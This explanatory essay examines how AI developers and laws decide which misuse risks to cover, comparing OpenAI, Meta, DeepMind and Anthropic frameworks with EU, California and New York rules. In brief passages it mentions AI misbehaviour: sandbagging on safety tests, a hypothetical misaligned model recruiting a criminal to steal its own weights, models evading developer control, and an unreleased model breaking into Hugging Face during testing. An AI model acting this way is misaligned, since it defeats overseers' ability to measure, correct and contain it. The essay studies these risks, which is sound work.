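# Which misuse risks AI developers put in their threat models: direct attacks and indirect sources of harm

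## What a misuse threat model is, and what "direct" and "indirect" mean

A threat model is a structured account of who could cause harm with a system, by what steps, and with what result. Companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, write threat models about misuse, which is the use of an AI system by someone who intends harm. One might describe a small group that wants to release a pathogen, the stages at which a chatbot could help, and the likely number of deaths. The company then tests its AI model for the abilities those stages require, and uses the results to decide on safeguards and release.

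No company can test for every harm that someone might do with a general-purpose tool, so every threat model leaves some out. A person who asks a chatbot for help with an attack is easy to include. Harm is harder to include when it reaches the victim through another company's product, a copy of the model, or millions of small uses that no attacker planned. People call all three "indirect", although they have little in common, so a developer that excludes "indirect" harm could be excluding any of them.

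### Threat modelling in computer security

The practice is older than modern AI. When people began sharing computers in the early 1960s, some looked for weaknesses to exploit for gain, and over the following decades engineers developed methods for listing what an intruder might try. In 1998 the security specialist Bruce Schneier published an analysis that used attack trees, which put the attacker's goal at the root and the possible ways of reaching it at the leaves. To read a company's payroll file, for example, an intruder could bribe a clerk, exploit a flaw in the database, or get an administrator's password. The password branch divides again, since the intruder could guess the password or trick the administrator into typing it on a fake page. The defender judges which leaves a given intruder could manage and looks for controls that block them. A year later Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit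 Garg of Microsoft devised STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege) that engineers can run through for each part of a system.

Whatever the notation, the analyst specifies an actor, a goal, a route, a target and a harm. For example, a dismissed employee (actor) who wants revenge (goal) might trick an administrator into revealing a password (route), open the payroll database (target) and publish everyone's salary (harm).

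All five also apply to AI misuse, but the defender's own system has a different role. The payroll database is the attacker's target, whereas a language model that drafts a fraudulent email is part of the route to a victim its developer has never met. The model works as intended, so keeping intruders out of it doesn't protect that victim, and the developer may never learn of the harm.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines threat modelling as a process for finding vulnerabilities in an AI system and anticipating how someone could exploit it, misuse it or otherwise cause harm with it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly for misuse, as a search for concrete, plausible ways in which threat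 actors (the people, groups or states that might try to cause harm) could do severe damage with a model's capabilities. The analyst works out what the model can do, who might want to use it and what they would do with it, and estimates the expected damage.

### What a developer does with the result

This exercise mainly produces a list of capabilities to test for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's account of how it makes this list. The developer starts from a catastrophic outcome and writes threat scenarios that lead to it, covering state and non-state actors and high and low skill levels. It then identifies the key capabilities that would let the actor carry out the scenario.

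Shah and colleagues describe the next steps. The developer puts together a set of tasks that stand in for the dangerous capability and runs the model on them. It also sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it will add safeguards, and links it to a score on the tasks. If the model scores below that, the developer makes a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) based on inability, meaning that the model cannot give an attacker the help the scenario requires.

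Above the threshold, the developer needs protections. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor use, limit access to vetted users and guard the model's parameters against theft. A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, then tries to get past these protections. Real attackers may put in far more effort than the testers can, so the developer gives the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser settings on them. If the testers still fail, the developer can use that as evidence for a different safety case, in which the model has the dangerous capability but attackers cannot easily reach it. Shah and colleagues concede that although red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, researchers have yet to work out how that difficulty relates to overall risk.

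Many companies publish their thresholds and the matching safeguards in a frontier safety framework, a policy on severe risks from their most capable models. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that issued or updated one in 2025. The typical commitment is conditional. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use a biological or chemical weapon, the company will tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models had reached that point, and released them with the extra safeguards as a precaution. The threat models behind such policies vary a good deal in detail, and some of the twelve developers surveyed in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) do not describe the attacker at all.

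This sequence is why the scope of a threat model matters. If a harm is missing from the scenarios, nobody designs a test for it, and without a test the framework has no threshold to trigger a safeguard. The company's terms of use may still forbid the conduct, and its ordinary filters may catch some of it, but the most demanding part of its safety work won't cover that harm.

A developer's options after release depend on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on servers the developer controls, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The developer can filter inputs and outputs, look for suspicious patterns, close accounts and roll out a fix to every user at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights. Bengio and colleagues stress that no one can recall such a release. Users can retrain the model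 to remove its refusals and can ignore any update. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can take copies down, which deters casual misusers, but a motivated person can find the model elsewhere.

A developer of an open-weight model has most of its control before release. It can release the model in stages, to larger and larger groups. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, which Bengio and colleagues report can be ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, though it may also reduce useful abilities. It can also attack its own model before release. OpenAI did this by retraining its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes, and reported that the retrained versions stayed below its high capability thresholds. A sensible threat model for open weights includes an attacker who has already removed the safeguards. The developer of a hosted model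 can rely on the safeguards to some extent, unless somebody steals the weights.

### Three questions inside the word "indirect"

"Indirect" mixes up three questions: whether anyone meant to cause the harm (intent), how many independent people or firms stand between the model and the victim (distance), and whether the harm falls heavily in one place or thinly across many (concentration).

Phishing, for example, is a common crime in which the attacker sends deceptive messages to trick people into giving up passwords or other sensitive data. The best messages are tailored to one recipient. This used to take a lot of work, so criminals had to choose between sending a few good emails and many bad ones. AI weakens that trade-off. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a tailored phishing email that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, inviting the target to join a research project on AI and cyber threats.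 Claude wrote it from a profile of the target that an AI system had also produced.

Consider four ways in which a language model could contribute to harm of this sort.

- A criminal asks the model to write the email, and sends it.
- A criminal signs up for a marketing product that runs on the model. The firm behind the product sells personalised sales emails to honest businesses, and the criminal uses it to write to victims.
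- A rival company trains its own model on the outputs of the first one, a technique known as distillation. The criminal uses the rival's model.
- Nobody commits a crime. Millions of people use the model to write ordinary messages, a polished and personal email stops being a sign that a real person took trouble over it, and recipients start to ignore genuine mail from their bank or their doctor.

| Case | Did anyone intend the harm? | Who stands between model and victim? | Is the harm concentrated? |
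|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal uses the model | Yes, the criminal | The criminal | Depends on the targets |
| Criminal uses a marketing product | Yes, the criminal; the firm did not | The firm and the criminal | Depends on the targets |
| Criminal uses a rival's distilled model | Yes, the criminal; the rival wanted a competing model | The rival developer and the criminal | Depends on the targets |
| People stop trusting genuine email | No | A very large number of honest senders | No, it is spread very thinly |

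The three criminal cases can end with the same email in the same inbox, but they differ in how far the original developer is from the crime, and therefore in what it can see. When the criminal types the request into the developer's own hosted chatbot, the developer can monitor the account and close it. When the request comes through the marketing product, it arrives under the firm's account, mixed with requests from honest businesses. After distillation, the developer sees nothing of the crime, because the only traffic it received was the rival's training queries, perhaps months earlier. In the case of lost trust, there is no wrongful request to refuse.

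Concentration varies independently of the other two. If the criminal takes a little money from each of ten thousand shoppers, the harm is diffuse, and each loss is too small to count as a catastrophe. If the criminal instead gets one hospital administrator's password and uses it to shut down the hospital's network, the harm is highly concentrated. Both harms are deliberate, and both can come directly from the developer's own model. A policy that covers only catastrophic events therefore leaves out a lot of phishing that is clearly direct.

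In the sense that best fits these distinctions, a direct attack is one in which a threat actor uses the developer's own model to prepare or carry out a harmful act. Indirect harm comes through a third party's product or model, through many small uses, or without any attacker. The two sometimes overlap, since a mass phishing campaign is a direct attack that does its damage through many small uses. It is usually clearer to say which of the three distinctions is at issue than to argue over the label. The developer may be unable to see or stop a direct attack, as when a criminal downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

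*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, uses "direct" in another sense, to describe a company's responsibility for harm. It recommends that auditors concentrate on risks where a company's action or inaction can be "directly linked" to a harmful outcome. This standard could cover the marketing product if the developer had neglected to check what its business customers were doing, even though two parties stand between the model and the victim. The proposal's list of intentional misuse is also broad, including fraud and sexual abuse imagery as well as cyberattacks and weapons.

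### Where existing schemes draw the line

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), an early and widely shared attempt to define the subject, came from a 2017 workshop in Oxford. It considers only scenarios in which an individual or organisation deploys AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. It excludes "indirect threats to security", such as mass unemployment and other second- or third-order effects of AI. It also excludes threats that arise from the interaction of actors who mean no harm, such as a race in which competing groups cut corners on safety, or a conflict that spirals out of control because autonomous weapons act too fast. It describes these threats as "real, important, and urgent" but leaves them for other work.

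They limited their scope to intentional harm. It includes the criminal with the marketing product and the criminal with the distilled model, because both use AI to harm somebody else. It can also include diffuse harm, such as the mass surveillance and automated propaganda covered in their section on political security, where a state or a campaign may affect millions of people slightly. Of the four email cases, it excludes only the loss of trust without a crime. They used the word "misuse" more loosely, though, calling algorithmic bias an "unintentional" form of it. Some later writers also count careless use as misuse, so the word alone does not show whether an author requires bad intent.

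Google DeepMind's scheme has four areas, which Shah and colleagues separate partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user is the adversary and instructs the AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system is the adversary and knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms that the system causes without realising it, such as overloading a power line that needed maintenance. Structural risks arise from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues sort risks this way because stopping a malicious person takes different tools from stopping a malicious AI system. They do not present the areas as mutually exclusive or exhaustive. For example, a misaligned system could recruit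 a criminal to help it steal its own weights, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

They develop technical approaches only for misuse and misalignment. They set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from them unlikely, and structural risks mainly because one developer can do little about them. The loss of trust in email is a structural risk. The distilled model is harder to classify because the definition of misuse is written as if there were only one user, one system and one developer. The criminal is misusing the rival's system against the rival's wishes, but the definition doesn't settle whether the developer of the original model is also responsible.

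Shah and colleagues also filter risks by severity, separately from intent. They consider only incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity, arguing that no one can safely wait to observe such harms before deciding how to respond. Ordinary phishing fits their description of misuse but is excluded because the harm is too small.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, has no such bar. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use ranges from scams, blackmail and fake sexual images to manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, so it includes ordinary phishing. Malfunctions include both unreliable systems and loss of control, which DeepMind's scheme would mostly divide between mistakes and misalignment. Systemic risks come from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and the report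 examines two of them, effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean the large-scale harm that the most capable models could do, which can include harm from a deliberate attack.

The report's systemic risks are close to DeepMind's structural risks, but DeepMind defines its category by whether any single agent is at fault, while the report defines its own by how widely people have adopted the technology. Bengio and colleagues also accept that their categories overlap. For example, they discuss the erosion of public trust in information under malicious use, as one possible result of manipulative AI content, but the same chapter describes manipulative effects that nobody intended. If honest senders reduce people's trust in email simply by using AI to write it, the harm fits the report's definition of a systemic risk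 much better than its definition of malicious use.

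## The criteria developers use to choose which risks to cover

Frontier safety frameworks cover only a few risks, and several companies have published their reasons for choosing them. OpenAI presents its criteria as a checklist in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

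1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path by which frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, could lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
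4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

OpenAI set a high severity threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. It leaves many smaller harms to its other safety work.

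Three capabilities meet the criteria: help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself. OpenAI calls these Tracked Categories. For each one, it maintains a threat model, sets two thresholds, and tests every model release that could plausibly reach a new threshold. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before release. It reaches the Critical threshold if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known biological threat, and Critical if an expert could use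 it to develop a highly dangerous new one.

OpenAI's Research Categories are risks that could cause or contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria for a Tracked Category. OpenAI commits to improving its threat models and tests for them, and to publishing summaries where it can, but it does not give them their own High and Critical thresholds. Some of them harm nobody directly. For instance, OpenAI studies sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a safety test, because it could hide a dangerous ability in one of the Tracked Categories.

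Nuclear weapons are also a Research Category, although they would meet the severity criterion more easily than almost any other risk. OpenAI says that much of the necessary expertise is secret and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. A risk can therefore be left off the tracked list because OpenAI can't measure it well, so we can't infer much about its severity from its absence.

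OpenAI seems to have applied the tests less strictly to self-improvement. It describes that risk as a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities with "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", which is hard to reconcile with the requirement for an identifiable path to the harm. I wouldn't conclude that self-improvement should come off the list, but the checklist clearly leaves room for judgement.

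OpenAI is now revising the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company became more concerned after the breach of Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. One of OpenAI's own unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during testing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

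In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but its *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, rates Astra Critical under the existing framework. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company gave another model the same rating in November. OpenAI had not replaced the framework by then, and the five tests of April 2025 still apply.

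### How other developers choose

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) comes from an industry body whose members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It gives four features of the risks that suit a frontier framework:

- heightened marginal risk, so that the model is more than a similarly effective substitute for a search engine or another existing tool
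- severity and scale
- credibility, meaning a believable path to extreme harm
- velocity and irreversibility, so that the harm could be instantaneous or impossible to reverse once something sets it off

The Forum's criteria overlap heavily with OpenAI's but don't include measurability. The Forum also counts an unlikely risk as credible if the path to it makes sense, but warns developers against too much speculation.

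The Forum also has in mind a lower financial threshold, tens of billions of dollars in damage, which is a tenth of OpenAI's figure. This is similar to its government benchmark, the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. A cyberattack that did $50 billion of damage and killed nobody would count as large-scale for the Forum but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

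Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts with catastrophic outcomes and works backwards to the capabilities the company should test for. Meta argues that this order keeps a framework useful for longer because the outcomes worth preventing change less than the abilities of any particular model.

Meta uses four criteria to choose the outcomes: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's list is similar, and OpenAI credits an earlier version of Meta's framework as an influence. Meta has no separate test for measurability, but it calls a risk plausible only if it can simulate a scenario for it, which has a similar effect.

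Meta acknowledges that the last criterion excludes some catastrophic harms, those that unfold gradually or can be partly remedied, and it assigns these to its other safety processes. The criterion therefore selects harms by speed and reversibility, not size, so a gradual harm would be excluded even if it did as much total damage as a sudden one that qualifies.

Google DeepMind (2025) describes its selection of risks as proportionate. Its framework sets Critical Capability Levels, and in September 2025 the company sharpened their definitions to identify the threats that need its most rigorous governance. Its assessments include a systematic search for risks, an analysis of the model's capabilities and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. Shah and colleagues follow the same logic when they filter misuse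 risks by severity, giving the strictest treatment to harm on the largest scale.

### Three risks put through the tests

OpenAI gives only brief reasons for its decisions on individual risks. The table shows how OpenAI's published criteria might apply to a biological weapon, mass fraud and slow damage to public trust. The verdicts are interpretations of the criteria's wording, and some are close calls.

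| Test | Biological weapon made by novices | Mass fraud by many criminals | Slow damage to public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Pass | Pass | Doubtful |
| Measurable | Pass, using stand-in tasks | Probably a pass | Fail |
| Severe | Pass | Fail for one gang; unclear for all gangs together | Fail, unless it leads to deaths or huge losses |
| Net new | Pass, for this kind of attacker | Arguable, on grounds of cost | Doubtful |
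| Instantaneous or irremediable | Pass | Fail | Not instantaneous; possibly irremediable |

If a few people with basic scientific training released a known pathogen, they could kill thousands. OpenAI divides the path to such a release into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Domain experts have written tests for each stage, including questions about fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong.

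Biological weapons seem to pass the net-new test even though some governments made them long before 2021, because the test applies to a particular kind of attacker, and OpenAI's concern is that a model could give novices an ability they would otherwise lack. On the last test, the harm isn't strictly instantaneous, since infected people may not fall ill for days, but once a disease is spreading there may be no feasible way to prevent a large number of deaths. The case is weakest on measurement, because answering questions about laboratory work is very different from making a weapon. OpenAI treats its automated tests as proxies and can follow them with more expensive studies, including work in a real laboratory.

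Hundreds of criminal groups could use models to commit mass fraud by holding conversations with victims, winning their confidence and taking their savings. This path is plausible, and a developer could test how well a model does each part of the job. One gang wouldn't come near to causing losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. All of them together might over several years, but OpenAI's definition doesn't specify whether to add up the losses caused by unrelated criminals. Fraud also existed long before frontier AI, although a model might run it more cheaply than any gang could before.

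Mass fraud fails the fifth test however one counts the losses. Each victim feels the loss immediately, but the losses take months or years to reach a total that might qualify as severe. In that time, banks can block payments, platforms can close accounts, and the developer can improve its safeguards.

Yet Meta, whose criteria are nearly identical, includes fraud. One of its catastrophic cyber outcomes is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams". In Meta's scenario, AI helps choose and groom victims, evade detection and move the money, at a much lower cost than without frontier AI. Meta puts no dollar figure on "significant", which makes the severity criterion easier to meet. It may also think automated laundering would stop victims from getting their money back, though it doesn't give its reasoning on this point. Which risks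 a company covers therefore depends on how it describes them as well as on its criteria. A description of fraud that stresses one coordinated operation will meet the criteria more easily than one that stresses thousands of small thefts.

Damage to public trust is hard to fit to the criteria developers use. AI-written messages could plausibly make people doubt genuine warnings from doctors or election officials, but the path from there to thousands of deaths is long and depends on much besides the model. Tests before release could not closely track the damage, because it depends on how many people use the model and how institutions respond. Loss of trust also doesn't count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, which includes only deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. Nor is the harm clearly new, since people were already spreading falsehoods effectively in 2021.

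The fifth test doesn't clearly exclude this risk. The damage is gradual rather than instantaneous, but lost trust might be very hard to restore, and someone who believed that no feasible remedy existed could argue that the risk passes as irremediable. It would still fail the tests of measurability and severity.

### The removal of persuasion

The most contested use of these criteria concerns persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do. OpenAI made persuasion a tracked category in the first version of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, and removed it in April 2025.

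The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), assigned the risk to other parts of the company's work. These include the Model Spec (OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse such as influence operations (organised and often covert attempts to sway opinion).

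In the framework itself, OpenAI gave two reasons for not covering persuasion risks. It said they did not fit its criteria, and it referred to its definition of severe harm but did not go through each of the five tests. It also argued that many of these risks need society-wide solutions. It cited its own contributions to these, including its role in C2PA, a group that works on ways to show where digital content came from, and its support for state laws in Florida and California on the origin of AI content. It said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are.

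The Frontier Model Forum's general argument for keeping frontier frameworks narrow would support this decision. These frameworks can require a company to delay a release or stop development, so the Forum wants to reserve them for risks that justify such measures. It also notes that governments in different countries generally acknowledge the risks now on the list, but that culture may affect how people see other AI risks. Persuasion is one such risk, because governments disagree about where political argument ends and manipulation begins, while most would agree that a nerve agent is dangerous.

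However, the removal changes when OpenAI has to act. Usage rules and investigations mostly address conduct that OpenAI can observe after release. They can catch a clumsy influence operation, but without a threshold, OpenAI doesn't have to delay a model's release because it is highly persuasive. OpenAI's appeal to society-wide solutions doesn't fully resolve this problem, because society also has a large part in preventing pandemics and cyberattacks, and OpenAI tracks both risks. Its better argument is that the risk is hard to measure. A test can show that a model changes opinions in a short conversation, but it is much harder to say what score would imply thousands of deaths.

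Other criticism of the 2025 revision concerns the risks that OpenAI kept. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially for cyber, and objects that the framework contains little about the actual tests. It also points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. On this view, the value of listing a risk depends entirely on the threshold and safeguards that come with it.

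OpenAI (2026) has since brought manipulation back into its published policies by listing harmful manipulation among the risks in its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document about its legal obligations. In the announcement of that document, OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Anthropic's policy and the release of Claude Mythos Preview

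Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July 2026, covers a different set of risks. Its central table has four rows, each with a capability threshold:

- help for people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- help for a well-resourced team to develop new ones, in place of scarce human experts
- AI systems that organisations rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, raising the odds of a later catastrophe
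- AI systems that could automate or dramatically accelerate research in key fields, starting with AI itself

Anthropic describes catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, but it sets no numerical bar for severity. Its policy also has no checklist like OpenAI's. Instead, Anthropic promises to state its criteria for choosing threat models in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It says it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, so it leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy, which governs what customers may do, and to its research on AI's effects on society.

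None of the four rows is about cyberattacks. Cybersecurity comes up mainly as protection for Anthropic's own models against theft. The row on automated research also includes a recommendation that a developer show that no user, even one backed by a powerful state, has become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. That wording is broad enough to include a cyberattack, but it applies only after a model can automate or greatly accelerate research. A model could be very good at breaking into computers well before then.

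Cyber risk nevertheless shaped Anthropic's decision to restrict the release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The policy's changelog records no cyber threshold added or removed between the February 2026 rewrite and version 3.4, so no such threshold can have forced the decision. The policy also lets Anthropic take cautionary action, such as declining to deploy a model, in circumstances that its formal commitments don't cover. In April 2026, Anthropic revised the text to make clear that it might pause development or deployment in such cases.

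OpenAI imposed a similar restriction through a more formal process. It rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical under its framework and, as CNA reports, released it to a small group of vetted customers. Anthropic also worries about cyberattacks, but someone who read only the two frameworks would conclude that it doesn't, because Anthropic acts on more risks than its list of thresholds covers.

The difference still matters to outsiders because a published threshold lets them ask whether a model has crossed it and whether the promised safeguards are in place. They have no published standard for checking a discretionary restriction, which the company can lift without changing its policy.

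## What laws and official standards require developers to cover

OpenAI could drop persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because no law required the company to track it there. Developers have less freedom to choose which risks to cover in the documents they write for regulators. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest developers assess severe risks, and each law defines those risks. The three American definitions are almost the same and are much narrower than the European one.

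### The European Union's open-ended definition

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the company must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. Under the Act, a systemic risk has three features:

- It is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
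- It has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, the series of companies that build on the model, sell products made with it and use them.

The definition doesn't require an attacker, a single event or a minimum number of deaths, and its third feature allows for other companies between the model and the victim. A harm can therefore count even if it is unintended, distant and thinly spread. The main limit is the first feature, which requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced models. If people stop trusting email because machines write so much of it, the harm may well affect society as a whole. But a developer could argue that this risk doesn't meet the first requirement,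 because small, old models can write polite emails too.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that details the requirements of the EU AI Act. Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign, but still has to meet the Act's duties by other means.

Signatories to the Code's Safety and Security chapter must always consider four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also run a structured search for other risks, starting from the areas of harm in the Act, and write scenarios for each risk they identify as systemic.

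The Code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting what people believe or do by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Of the four specified risks, it is the most likely to have small effects on a great many people. But "targeting" suggests intent, so the Code could cover an unplanned loss of trust only through its open search for other risks.

Developers have considerable discretion in that search because they make the first judgement on whether a risk is systemic. But they couldn't simply use OpenAI's five tests instead. The Code treats speed and irreversibility as features that can add to a systemic risk, whereas OpenAI tracks a harm only if it is instantaneous or irremediable. A slow harm that society could partly repair would fail OpenAI's test but might still be systemic under the Code.

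### California's single incident

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Act in a public archive of AI laws, gives the full definition. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute to" one of two results: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

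- It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

These thresholds are low by the industry's standards. California's law covers disasters a small fraction of the size that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts as severe. An earlier draft of the law, considered by the State Assembly, set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people.

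The single-incident condition does far more to exclude diffuse harm. If 300 criminal gangs each used a model to steal $5 million, they would take $1.5 billion in total, which exceeds the damage figure, but no single theft would come close to it. If one automated scam took $600 from each of 2.5 million people, the same total might count, because the law includes theft by false pretence. That would depend on whether a court treated the scam as one incident or as millions, and the Act doesn't define "incident".

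Some concentrated, deliberate attacks also fall outside the definition. A hacker might use a model to find flaws in a hospital's network, choose which ones to exploit, and shut the hospital down, killing 60 patients. The attack is a single incident with enough deaths, but it doesn't fit the second route because the hacker supervised it throughout. If the hacker had named a target and left the model to do the rest, the attack would come closer to fitting. California's definition therefore works well for a person who gets help with a weapon and for a model that acts alone, but poorly for the ordinary case of a skilled criminal who uses a model as an assistant.

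The Act also has three exclusions, two of which cover lawful activity by the federal government and harm from a model combined with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A developer couldn't use the software exclusion to disclaim every harm that comes through a customer's product, because a model central to the product may contribute materially.

The third excludes information that is already public "in a substantially similar form", but only if the public source is something other than a foundation model. A developer can cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not a rival's chatbot. Without that condition, each developer could excuse its own model by citing the others.

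None of this covers a loss of trust or privacy in itself. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the Act's subject with more immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy. The duty to report incidents is somewhat wider than the duty to assess risks, because developers must report a theft of model weights that leads to even one death or bodily injury, without the 50-victim threshold.

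### New York and the "intervening human actor"

In most misuse, a person carries out the harm with the model's help. For example, a chatbot may explain how to grow a pathogen, but someone else grows and releases it. New York's legislators tried two versions of a rule for when the developer should be held responsible for that person's act, then removed it.

An early version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, printed by the State Senate as S. 6953-A, covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through certain conduct by the model itself. Harm inflicted by an intervening human actor counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the actor to inflict it. This is close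 to a test of uplift, the gain in what a person can do with a model. The test applied whether or not the developer could have foreseen or prevented the act.

Under ordinary negligence law, if one party is careless and a second person's conduct then leads to an injury, a court has to decide whether that conduct breaks the link between the carelessness and the injury. The court's answer usually depends mostly on whether the conduct was foreseeable. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980), a driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, drove into a street excavation and hit a worker. The contractor blamed the driver, but New York's highest court upheld the finding against the contractor, because a car entering the site was exactly the danger that a proper barrier would have guarded against.

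Courts are reluctant to hold someone responsible for another person's deliberate crime, but they may do so when the crime was foreseeable. A landlord who leaves the street door unlocked after a series of burglaries may be liable to the next victim, because the lock is there to keep burglars out. A developer whose own tests show that a model can guide a novice to a biological weapon, and who releases it without safeguards, is arguably in a similar position. The argument is much weaker if the attacker used the model in a way that nobody had reason to expect.

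The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, printed as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), moved towards this approach. The developer would answer for an intervening person's harm only if three things were true:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
- The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
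- A different design, better security or other safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

The third condition protects a developer that took every reasonable precaution, which the earlier draft didn't do. The second condition, if "probable" were read strictly, could have excluded the rare, extreme misuse that the law was mainly about. Almost nobody who uses a chatbot will attempt a biological attack, so a developer could argue that such an attack is foreseeable but not "probable", however many people it might kill.

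Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would change it. In her memorandum, she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the replacement in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The replacement bill, introduced as S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its 50-person threshold, single-incident requirement and three exclusions. It has no clause on intervening human actors, but it lets a large developer argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for the harm, as the December 2025 text did.

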